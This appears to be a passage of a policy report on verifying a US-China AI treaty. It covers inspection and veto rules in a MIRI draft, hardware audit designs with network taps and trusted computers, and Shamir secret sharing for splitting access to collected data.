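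Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector, and the developer must submit all its code and training data. The inspectors work at the site and check that the run uses only techniques from an approved list. Greywater would reach 10²² operations in 200 seconds, so almost any serious training at a large site would need both signatures. Each government could hold up its rival's medical or industrial models by refusing to sign, and Article IV doesn't require an inspector to give reasons. The main restraint would be the threat of retaliation. The INF inspectors faced similar pressure, because Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah.

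Articles V to VII cover the chips. Owners must keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility, and each government must update its list of clusters every 90 days. The technical body also tracks new chips from the factory to the data center. Inspectors, cameras and power meters monitor declared sites continuously. If the technical body concludes that it can no longer tell what the chips at a declared site are doing, the owner must switch them off. This is a safe default, but the host government, as a Council member, could veto that conclusion.

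They relax the rules for sensitive facilities, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, where foreign inspectors would have less physical access and instruments would do more of the monitoring. ABACC's inspectors, by contrast, go onto a navy base. Relaxing the rules may be necessary to get any agreement, but a government that planned to cheat would probably do so at one of these sensitive facilities.

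Under Article X, any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but both Council members must approve it. The host must then grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the host and the party that asked for the inspection. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The technical body passes everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing.

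### Can a suspect veto its own inspection?

Suppose American satellites spot an unusual heat source at a Chinese industrial site, and the United States requests a challenge inspection. China sits on the Council and can veto the request, because Article X does not require a member to abstain when the suspected site is its own. Even if China agrees in principle, it can object to the proposed inspectors. The United States could likewise block a Chinese request to inspect an American site. Either government could also protect an ally, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically failed to request challenge inspections of countries with a great-power patron.

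In the previous section's binomial model, each party had a fixed 10% chance of refusing. That is too optimistic here because a guilty state has far more reason to refuse than an innocent one, so a Council veto blocks inspections mainly when they would find something. Scher and colleagues modeled their mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless the governing council votes to stop it.

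A refusal does reveal something. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that the site is illegal, that a guilty China would refuse 90% of the time, and that an innocent China would refuse 30% of the time to protect military secrets. By Bayes' rule, the chance of guilt after a refusal is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

This is higher than before, but too low to justify drastic action. If safer inspection methods meant that an innocent China would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance that China is guilty to 67%. These probabilities are all invented, but they illustrate how protecting secrets also helps to expose cheats, by removing a believable excuse for refusing. Under the current draft, challenge inspections would mostly help innocent states that want to clear their names.

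A simple remedy could be to let either Council member order an inspection alone, up to the limit of 20 a year. As at ABACC, the technical body could then choose the team from a list that both sides had approved in advance, so the suspected state couldn't stall by rejecting inspectors. That state could still refuse entry, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty instead of exercising a right under it.

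### What national verification can make up for

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to run their own verification too, using their intelligence agencies and the unfiltered data from the technical body. Neither government needs the Council's permission to conclude that the other is cheating. Article X of their proposed treaty forbids parties to interfere with national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intelligence a state uses to check on others, or to hide things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten older clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties, so including such protections in a treaty open to every country would be new.

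A host can also help a rival inspect by satellite without admitting inspectors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the INF Treaty required a party with certain permitted mobile missiles to open the roofs of the missile shelters and display the missiles within six hours of a request. An AI agreement could similarly let a state ask its rival to switch off a declared data center for an hour, then use satellites to check whether the center's heat output fell by as much as the declared number of chips implied.

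National verification should work well for very large sites and poorly for small ones. Scher and colleagues judge how easy it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The times in this table apply if each chip runs as fast as Greywater's and the whole site works on a single training run.

| Chips at a hidden site | Time to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
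| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Intelligence services can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 231 days | May be quite difficult |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips is probably the most worrying case, because it might escape notice and a training run there would reach the ban's threshold in just over three weeks. With 10,000 chips, the run could be over before the Council had discussed an inspection if the United States first asked for an explanation, since China would have up to five days to give one under Article XI. Sites therefore have to be detected while they are being built or supplied with chips, which is why the draft also tracks chip production and protects whistleblowers, who could receive asylum abroad. The two governments could also interview AI researchers in each other's countries and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

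An American intelligence finding might convince the US government, but other governments could see it as a move in the rivalry with China, particularly if the evidence had to stay secret. Only the United States and China are entitled to all the technical body's information, so other members would often have to choose between two rival accounts without being able to check either.

If one government is convinced of a violation but the Council is blocked, Article XII allows "protective actions". These are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, but they include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centers. The Council reviews each action afterward, but if that review needs consensus like its other decisions, the state that attacked could veto a finding against itself. National verification thus prevents a veto from hiding a violation completely, but the only way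 to act on its findings may be dangerous. Scher and colleagues hope that their deadlines, set in hours and days, are short enough for states to wait for a ruling. A veto at the inspection stage makes states less likely to wait, because there may never be a ruling.

### Spies, trade secrets and the number of visits

Disputes over the number of inspections have helped prevent an agreement before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later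 that year excluded underground tests, which would have required inspections.

According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments rather than scientific calculations. Each judgment balanced how much uncertainty a government could accept against the fear that inspectors would spy. Scher and colleagues describe the figures in their draft, including the limit of 20 challenge inspections, as best guesses that need further study.

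A small inspection quota can deter large-scale cheating but offers much less protection against a single violation. Suppose Votkinsk shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented number) and the Americans had no scanner, only their eight canister openings. If one of the 80 were a disguised SS-20, they would have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67%. Large-scale cheating is usually what matters with missiles, but Scher and colleagues believe that one violation could be decisive with superintelligence. Inspections of suspected AI sites would therefore have to depend on good tips rather than random choice.

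More visits would also risk exposing more secrets. The INF inspectors could stay outside the factory because a missile eventually has to leave it, but a trained model can leave a data center through a cable. Inspectors can get some clues from outside by measuring power, heat and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think reliable verification would probably require cameras, instruments or inspectors inside. To limit leaks, they propose supervising and logging access to code and data, and forbidding inspectors to take storage devices out. An expert inspector could still remember a training technique that is worth billions of dollars and might fit on a single page.

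The strictness of the agreement affects how much inspectors could steal. Under the MIRI draft, monitored runs may use only techniques from an approved list, and research into better ones is banned, so inspectors should see fewer secrets. Daley considers a milder agreement in which the United States and China keep developing AI but declare large training runs in advance. Governments would probably find this easier to sign, but their companies would still be competing, and every inspection would expose methods that a rival could use.

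Daley argues that these pressures reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI may speed up this cycle, because better software can extract more information from the same records. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory plans to release its next model.

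Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and that the system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information. The MIRI draft instead has the technical body share information unfiltered. This prevents the body from hiding evidence from either government, which protects against capture, but it also gives each government everything the body learns about its rival and every other member. Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filtering would work against a determined state. The next section covers the computing methods that might make it possible.

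### A Chinese and Western paper on first steps

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) take a more gradual approach than Scher and colleagues. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published the paper on November 24, 2026, days after the Shenzhen summit. Its 12 authors include both Chinese and Western researchers. Drawing on past cooperation, Shih, Song and colleagues ask what verification could and couldn't do for the two countries. They then look at how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, such as "no run at this site exceeded 10²⁴ operations" rather than "we develop AI responsibly."

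Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Oversight relies on people and institutions that examine what a developer does, as mutual inspection would. Proofs would let a developer demonstrate a fact about its work while revealing little else, and infrastructure-based checks would use the chips and data centers themselves. Combining them could help if a host shut out the inspectors, because a meter or a cryptographic record might still provide evidence, much as the Americans at Votkinsk could open a canister when they couldn't use the scanner. But Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and talks with governments and industry.

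Other researchers are fairly optimistic about the technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still found that states could verify many possible agreements. With serious effort, they could check compliance with rules on data centers within a few years. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considered the dangers of joint research, such as leaking secrets, helping a rival catch up, or letting it plant a hidden flaw in shared equipment, and judged verification one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation.

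There is less agreement about whether the two governments should discuss it now. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice and not become an arms control negotiation. Both camps might accept joint tests of monitoring equipment, since these would not commit either government to a treaty. Daley points to a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ideas that governments later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones before either government has agreed to admit inspectors.

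## How can rivals examine the same evidence without trusting each other's computers?

Daley's filter would tell a verifier only whether a site follows the rules. The computer that runs the filter must read the prover's secrets. The verifier has little reason to trust the output if the prover supplies that computer, but if the verifier supplies it, a rival's machine would read the prover's models and its customers' data. Engineers have tried to build a single computer that both sides trust. More recent designs let each side use its own computer and release only output that matches.

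### Why neither side will rely on the other's chips

Nobody can look inside a finished AI chip and confirm that it does only what its maker promises. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that every known way of imaging all of them destroys the chip. Inspectors could take a sample apart, but they can't prove that two chips are identical, so finding nothing wrong with the sample wouldn't show that the chips still in use can be trusted. They could watch the chips being made instead, but companies like TSMC and Nvidia guard their methods closely, and their governments would probably see such access as a security risk.

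Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, hardware features that hide data from the machine's owner and let an outsider confirm which program ran. But the outsider has to trust the chip's maker, and a government is unlikely to believe that a company in a rival country would resist pressure from its own authorities. Their security record is also mixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon itself, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about as many data center chips as the company shipped in 2023, would cost around $120 billion.

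### Thirty years of trying with warheads

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem since the late 1980s. Before a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors want to know that it is real. They could check by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would also reveal the weapon's design. Laboratories therefore built "information barriers", devices that take in the secret readings and display only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that no device had satisfied both sides after almost thirty years of research.

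Most of the designers wanted simple devices, but few managed to build them. One system, made for a joint project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA, used four computers to gather data and a fifth to combine it. A later version ran on Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer whose processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, all of which enthusiasts have mapped. Nobody had yet planned these warhead inspections when the processor was made, so it is very unlikely that anyone hid something in it to defeat them. Their machine sorted gamma rays into 12 energy bands, compared them with a reference and detected subtle differences in two to three minutes, but they tested it on small laboratory sources, not weapons.

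Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The field still hasn't settled on a method. In 2020, *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* called it an open challenge to obtain data that distrustful parties can all accept, and in 2023 *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* described the best protocol as not yet fully worked out.

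An Apple IIe can't rerun a language model, so AI monitors can't copy these devices directly. They can still apply the same principle of keeping whatever both sides must trust as simple as possible.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) applies this principle to a whole data center. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its mistakes. The parts that both sides must trust are mostly optical, and none of them is a chip. One example is a splitter made by fusing two strands of glass fiber, which either side can examine under a microscope.

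Suppose a customer asks a model at Greywater to summarize a contract. The request arrives through a fiber cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, and the summary leaves by the same route. The tap doesn't distinguish the request from the file transfers and other customers' traffic around it. It divides the traffic into groups and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the data, and it serves as the cryptographic commitment. The verifier receives only the hashes and cannot reconstruct the contract from them.

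Because the tap is trusted by the verifier, the prover needs to know that it sends out only hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the prover a copy of the output, which it compares with hashes computed from its own record of the traffic. The prover also runs a relay that resends the hashes with its own laser and at its own pace, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. A second splitter, after the relay, lets the verifier's equipment check that the relay did not alter the hashes.

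Network traffic also needs some random numbers, and whoever picks them could hide a message in them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, solve this by having both sides generate the numbers together. The prover's and verifier's devices each commit to a number, then reveal it. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the prover chose 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as either number was, and neither side can steer it because each committed before seeing the other's number.

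The prover keeps the full data and a log of what it says its machines were doing. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated audit room inside Greywater. The prover must then supply the matching data. Cankaya recommends at least three separate computer systems in this room, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The systems should have different suppliers, hardware and software. Each system checks that the data match the hashes, reruns the model on the customer's request and compares the new summary with the logged one. It then screens the work for violations, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list.

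Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Each party therefore pairs the chips with a small, simple computer it trusts, called its trusted computing base. This computer gives the chips the customer's request but not the logged answer, so the chips can match that answer only by doing the calculation.

The match should be exact, which is difficult because computers round their results. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds a great many numbers, in an order that depends partly on how many requests it handles at once. The prover must log the number of requests, along with the chip type, the software and the exact model, so that the other computers can add in the same order.

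The contract stays in the building throughout. If all the computers reach the same verdict, a short result leaves the room through the same kind of relay and goes to both sides. After a clean check, this result might contain only the hashes the verifier had picked.

The verifier needs to open only a few records unless violations are very rare. If a share p of the records break the rules and the verifier opens n at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one violation per thousand records, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding one, whether Greywater has served a million requests or a billion. But if only 100 requests in a billion broke the rules, 3,000 checks would have a 0.03% chance. Sampling can easily miss a few isolated violations, as could the canister openings at Votkinsk.

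### What each side still has to trust

The verifier's equipment sits in its rival's building, so the verifier depends on cameras, guards and inspections to reveal any interference. It also has to know that all traffic passes through a tap. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes the monitored cables are the only way out of the site, and they leave the physical monitoring to others. Rivals would therefore still need to inspect each other's sites, but the inspectors would check cables, seals and splitters and would not need to read code.

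The prover takes its greatest risk in the audit room, where a computer it distrusts reads its secrets in full. Cankaya thinks a very slow leak from the main data center would be tolerable, because little useful AI work could get out that way, but that practically no leak from the audit room to the verifier would be. The room may need only three server racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than all of Greywater.

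Baker and colleagues describe a simpler division, in which the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers in an inner room, and the prover controls the outer room. The prover supervises the operators, searches them when they leave and limits how much information goes out. This arrangement doesn't require different computers to produce matching results, but the prover may not understand all the information that leaves.

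### When the computers disagree

In Cankaya's design, a prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright, because it was responsible for keeping the data. If the rerun gives a different answer from the logged one, either the log is false or something broke, and somebody has to investigate. If the computers in the audit room produce different results, they release nothing, and this also triggers an investigation.

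A compromised computer in the audit room could leak information by deliberately causing a fault, because the verifier would see that no result had come out. Cankaya counts each fault as a leak of one bit, or a single yes or no. Ten faults a year could not leak a model that fills trillions of bits, but one bit could answer a well-chosen question about a military project. The two sides would therefore agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before becoming suspicious.

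They can't set that number at zero, because hardware in large data centers fails often. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from Meta's records of training its Llama 3 model, one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, Greywater's 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. Most would only interrupt the work, but some could corrupt a result or a stored record and look like cheating.

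Suppose the verifier makes 3,000 checks a month and accidental faults cause a mismatch in one check in a thousand. An honest prover would average three mismatches a month, and a prover that also falsified one record in a thousand would average about six. But an honest prover would have six or more mismatches in about 8% of months, or roughly one month a year. If the verifier treated every such month as a violation, it would soon accuse an innocent state. Excusing them all would let a state that cheated blame its mismatches on faulty equipment.

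If a temporary glitch in the audit room caused the mismatch, the check would almost certainly succeed on a second run. A false record would fail every time, but so would an honest record that a faulty chip had corrupted during the original work. To distinguish between those two cases, investigators would need repair logs, the suspect chip or more of the prover's data, each of which would expose more secrets.

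Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system first to learn which false alarms are typical. Cankaya also wants them to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that always end in a finding of error or malice, but the draft doesn't specify those steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests human assessors as a last resort. They would study the disputed data in a sealed facility and send out a single bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far away. Because nobody can wipe their memories, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years in an extreme case. The Initiative considers this unworkable in most situations.

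### A veto built into the hardware

A result leaves the audit room only if the prover's, the verifier's and the third party's computers all agree. This 3-of-3 rule gives each party a veto. A guilty prover would have a motive to make its computer disagree, just as a guilty China or United States would have a motive to veto an inspection under the MIRI draft.

This veto is weaker than the one in the MIRI draft, because the verifier alone chooses the samples and keeps the hashes. Blocking one result doesn't erase the commitment, so the verifier can demand the same data again, perhaps with replacement computers. Repeated disagreements would also use up the fault allowance and draw attention. If investigators could see the third party's verdict, they would know which of the other two computers had disagreed with it. The founders could also let any two of the three computers release a result, but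 the prover would then lose its veto over false accusations and its protection against the other two computers releasing its secrets together.

Aarne and Petrie propose a similar veto on every AI chip. In one version, each chip has two rule-enforcing security processors, one from each rival bloc, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, if they believed the blocs wouldn't collude. The second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, so one bloc's enclosure might have to go inside the other's.

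A disagreement between duplicate processors stops the chip, whereas in Cankaya's audit room the data center keeps working while officials argue about a result. If each processor failed once in a million hours (an invented rate), Greywater's 200,000 processors would lock about five chips a day even if nobody cheated. A bloc that deliberately made its processors fail could lock many more.

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure that its rival couldn't open. They would not do the same with the security processors, because a hidden flaw might let the bloc that built them restrict its rival's chips.

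The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes holding the audit in a mutually verified data center controlled by a third country or an international body. The prover and verifier would both inspect the hardware and monitor the site. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. The prover would send its encrypted data there, and the computers would check the data against the earlier commitments, run the tests that both sides had approved and then delete everything. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory on its own if somebody attacked the site. This would stop the audit, but the prover would still have the original data and the verifier the commitments, so they could repeat it elsewhere.

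| Design | Who does the checking | What a disagreement does | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's audit room | Computers from each side and a third party, inside the prover's site | Withholds the result and starts an investigation | Optical parts and physical security |
| Duplicate security processors | One processor from each bloc, on every AI chip | Locks the device | The enclosure around the processors |
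| Neutral data center | Shared computers in a third country | Keeps data from entering or leaving | The shared hardware and, to some extent, the host |

The neutral site spares the prover from having a rival's computer on its own territory, but the prover has to send its secrets abroad. Both sides also have to trust the same hardware, which the nuclear laboratories failed to achieve. If the two sides can't agree on hardware, each could install its own computers at the neutral site, as in Cankaya's design. Cankaya leaves open whether to use a few shared sites or an audit room in every data center, but the shared sites would be easier to guard.

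### Six layers of evidence

None of these designs would find a secret data center, which would have no taps or audit room. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centers did nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence for these tasks.

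| Layer | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What the chips computed, in the most detail | A rival may have designed or made the chips |
| Network taps | Whether the data sent between chips fit the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis has unsolved technical problems |
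| Whistleblowers | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Other countries find it hard to check |

A power meter reveals little about what a model is doing, but it could show that Greywater had used far more electricity than its declared work required. If the taps failed for a week, the meter readings would still put an upper limit on how much undeclared work the site could have done. The last three layers could reveal sites that have neither taps nor meters. Taps and data access depend on the host's cooperation, but a foreign intelligence agency doesn't need the host's permission to operate.

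Separate layers also help a verifier tell a fault from cheating. Suppose the verifier starts with odds of 1 to 99 that Greywater is cheating, and each warning sign is ten times as likely if Greywater is cheating as if it isn't. A mismatch in the audit room raises the probability of cheating from 1% to about 9%. Power readings that are also too high raise it to 50%, and a credible whistleblower's report raises it to 91%. These figures are invented, and multiplying the odds is valid only if the warnings have separate causes. A broken cooling system, for example, might both corrupt calculations and increase power use.

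Baker and colleagues believe each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. For now, they expect a determined state could get around the three technical layers. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

### What exists so far

Many of the parts are already in use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to tap and record its trading network in Frankfurt, and fiber splitters are ordinary commercial products. Researchers at Rice University have built a high-speed device that strips hidden messages from network traffic. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns on a small language model with about four billion parameters. The reruns used software that imitates the original chip's rounding but isn't yet efficient.

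Nobody has yet assembled and tested the whole system. In a simulation, Cankaya and colleagues' gateway handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They expect proper hardware to close the gap, and estimate that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya lists more basic problems, including how to install and power the equipment securely and how a computer that detects a disagreement could raise an alarm that neither side can block.

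The other two designs have not been built either. Aarne and Petrie leave out the technical details of connecting two rival processors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks construction of a neutral data center could start immediately, but says no robust solutions to the center's security problems are publicly known.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the audit room unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so the prover could show that an approved model produced a certain answer without letting any other computer see the data. In one test, a single AI chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. Cankaya calculates that at that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95%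 confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

The prover could still refuse to supply a proof, but the verifier's computer could no longer block the check or leak secrets. Rounding is again the main obstacle, because the proofs work with whole numbers and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof remains unsolved.

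## How could access to the collected data be split among several key holders?

Cankaya's audit room leaves the full data with the prover, which could later refuse to hand them over. An agreement could instead send encrypted copies to an archive abroad and split the key among several holders. At Greywater, for example, any three of five scientific institutes can together open the files.

In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method, now known as secret sharing, for splitting a key so that no single share gives away any of it and the files stay readable if one share is lost. If the key were simply cut into five pieces, each piece would give away part of it, and losing any one would make the files unreadable.

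### A secret on a straight line

If the secret in Shamir's method is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line, any two holders can work out the secret together because two points determine a line. One holder alone cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 11 and the rule is 2-of-3. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so 21 becomes 4 and −12 becomes 5. The dealer, who sets up the system, picks a random slope, in this case 5, which gives the line f(x) = 11 + 5x.

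| Holder | Value of the line | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 5 = 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 11 + 10 = 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 + 15 = 26 | 9 |

Holders 1 and 2 are one step apart, and their shares differ by 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17, so the slope is 5. Going back one step from holder 1's share gives 16 − 5 = 11. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and their shares differ by 9 − 16 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, or 5 per step again, so these two holders also get 11.

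From its own share, holder 1 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 16. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 0 fits a slope of 16, and a secret of 3 fits a slope of 13. Since the dealer picked the slope at random, holder 1 cannot tell from the share whether any secret is more likely than another, even with a faster computer.

Greywater's 3-of-5 rule would need a curve, f(x) = s + ax + bx², because it takes three points to determine such a curve. In general, a k-of-n rule uses k − 1 random coefficients. A real system would replace 17 with a prime number almost 80 digits long. It would split only the key, not the files, so the shares would stay short however large the archive grew.

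The dealer knows the secret, which makes the dealer an obvious target, but the holders can create the shares without a dealer. Suppose the three holders choose the lines 3 + 2x, 6 + x and 2 + 2x, and each tells every other holder the value of its line at that holder's position. Holder 1 then has 5, 7 and 4, which add up to 16. Holder 2 has 7, 8 and 6, which add up to 21, or 4 modulo 17. Holder 3 has 9, 9 and 8, which add up to 26, or 9 modulo 17. These are the same shares as before, so the secret is again 11, but nobody has seen it.

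Holders can also renew their shares without changing the secret. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a design for the custody of digital assets, includes this as routine maintenance. One way is to add a random line that passes through zero, such as 3x, which turns the shares 16, 4 and 9 into 2, 10 and 1. A thief who stole holder 1's old share and later steals holder 2's new one would calculate 5 instead of the real secret, 11. But two former holders who kept their old shares could still recover the secret. To shut them out, the archive would have to re-encrypt its files under a new key.

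### Opening a file without assembling the key

If the holders combine their shares on one computer, whoever controls that computer learns the key and can open every file in the archive. Threshold decryption avoids this by letting each holder use its share separately.

For holders 1 and 2, the secret always equals twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, or 11 modulo 17. In one common type of encryption, each file comes with a number c, and opening the file requires raising c to the power of the secret key. Without revealing their shares, holder 1 calculates c¹⁶ and holder 2 calculates c⁴. Anyone can then square the first result and divide it by the second to get c²⁸. Powers of c repeat every 17 steps in the number system used, so c²⁸ equals c¹¹, the number that opens the file.

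If the institutes approve a request for Greywater's March readings, they therefore open only the March file. Shamir's shares are secure against any computer, but threshold decryption is safe only while nobody can work back from c¹⁶ to 16. This is meant to be impractical with large numbers, though a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do it. An archive of state secrets that had to stay secure for decades would need encryption designed to resist such machines.

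Holders can also sign documents in the same way, which is called threshold signing. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is already the most widely deployed use of joint computation on blockchains, where companies use it to safeguard customers' keys. The archive could require a threshold signature before it released a file. *FedPoP* (2025) points out that a threshold signature hides which holders took part. This could protect an institute from government reprisals, but nobody could later tell which institutes had approved an abusive request. If accountability mattered more than this protection, the archive could collect a separate signature from each institute that approved.

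### Getting an answer without seeing the data

A verifier often needs only one fact from the files. The three lines that added up to 11 + 5x also show how several parties can compute such a fact. Suppose the numbers 3, 6 and 2 were how many thousand AI chips each of three countries owned, instead of random numbers. Each country would hide its number in a line and distribute the points to the holders. Any two holders could then combine their sums to find the total of 11,000 chips, without any country announcing its own figure.

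The answer can still reveal secrets. If only the United States and China took part, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. To avoid this, they would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether each country was below its limit, which takes more computation than adding. Key holders could also collude. Under the 2-of-3 rule, any two could combine their points from one country's line and uncover its number. Requiring all three would prevent this but would give each of them a veto.

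*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) applied the stricter rule to a medical statistic that three sites calculated together. The sites encrypted their contributions with a method that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and every site had to partially decrypt each combined result before anyone could read it. Every coefficient matched an ordinary calculation to within two trillionths. In an earlier version, one coordinator held the whole key and could have read each site's contribution before adding them up.

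Running a large AI model through joint computation is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the leading system for this type of model takes about five minutes per token when the model has seven billion parameters. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer to one test question would take about three and a half days. Confidential computing hardware adds less than 7% to the running time, but rivals would have to trust the chip maker. For now, joint computation suits totals and simple comparisons better than model evaluations.

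Splitting a key also does not ensure that the stored data is complete, that the holders are available, or that they understand what they are approving. The holders cannot take back a file that somebody has read and copied. Three older systems have faced these problems.

### The internet's root key

When a browser looks up a web address, digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answer. The chain of signatures starts with a single root key. PTI, an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps this key in secure devices in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About every three months, people hold a ceremony at one of the two sites, where they use the root key to sign the working keys of Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the address system.

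PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to start a device. Their physical keys open the safe deposit boxes that hold the activation materials. A ceremony administrator, an internal witness and two safe controllers must also take part, bringing the minimum to seven people. Recovering the root key from a backup requires five of seven other people, who hold shares of the key that encrypts the backup. The 2025 edition keeps both thresholds.

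PTI calculates that if 5% of these people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be below one in a million. The officers provide only part of that protection, since three or more of the seven would be dishonest about once in 266 cases at that rate. The rest comes from multiplying by the chance that people in the other roles are also dishonest, which is valid only if their dishonesty is independent. ICANN and PTI staff normally fill those roles, so pressure from their employer could affect all of them at once.

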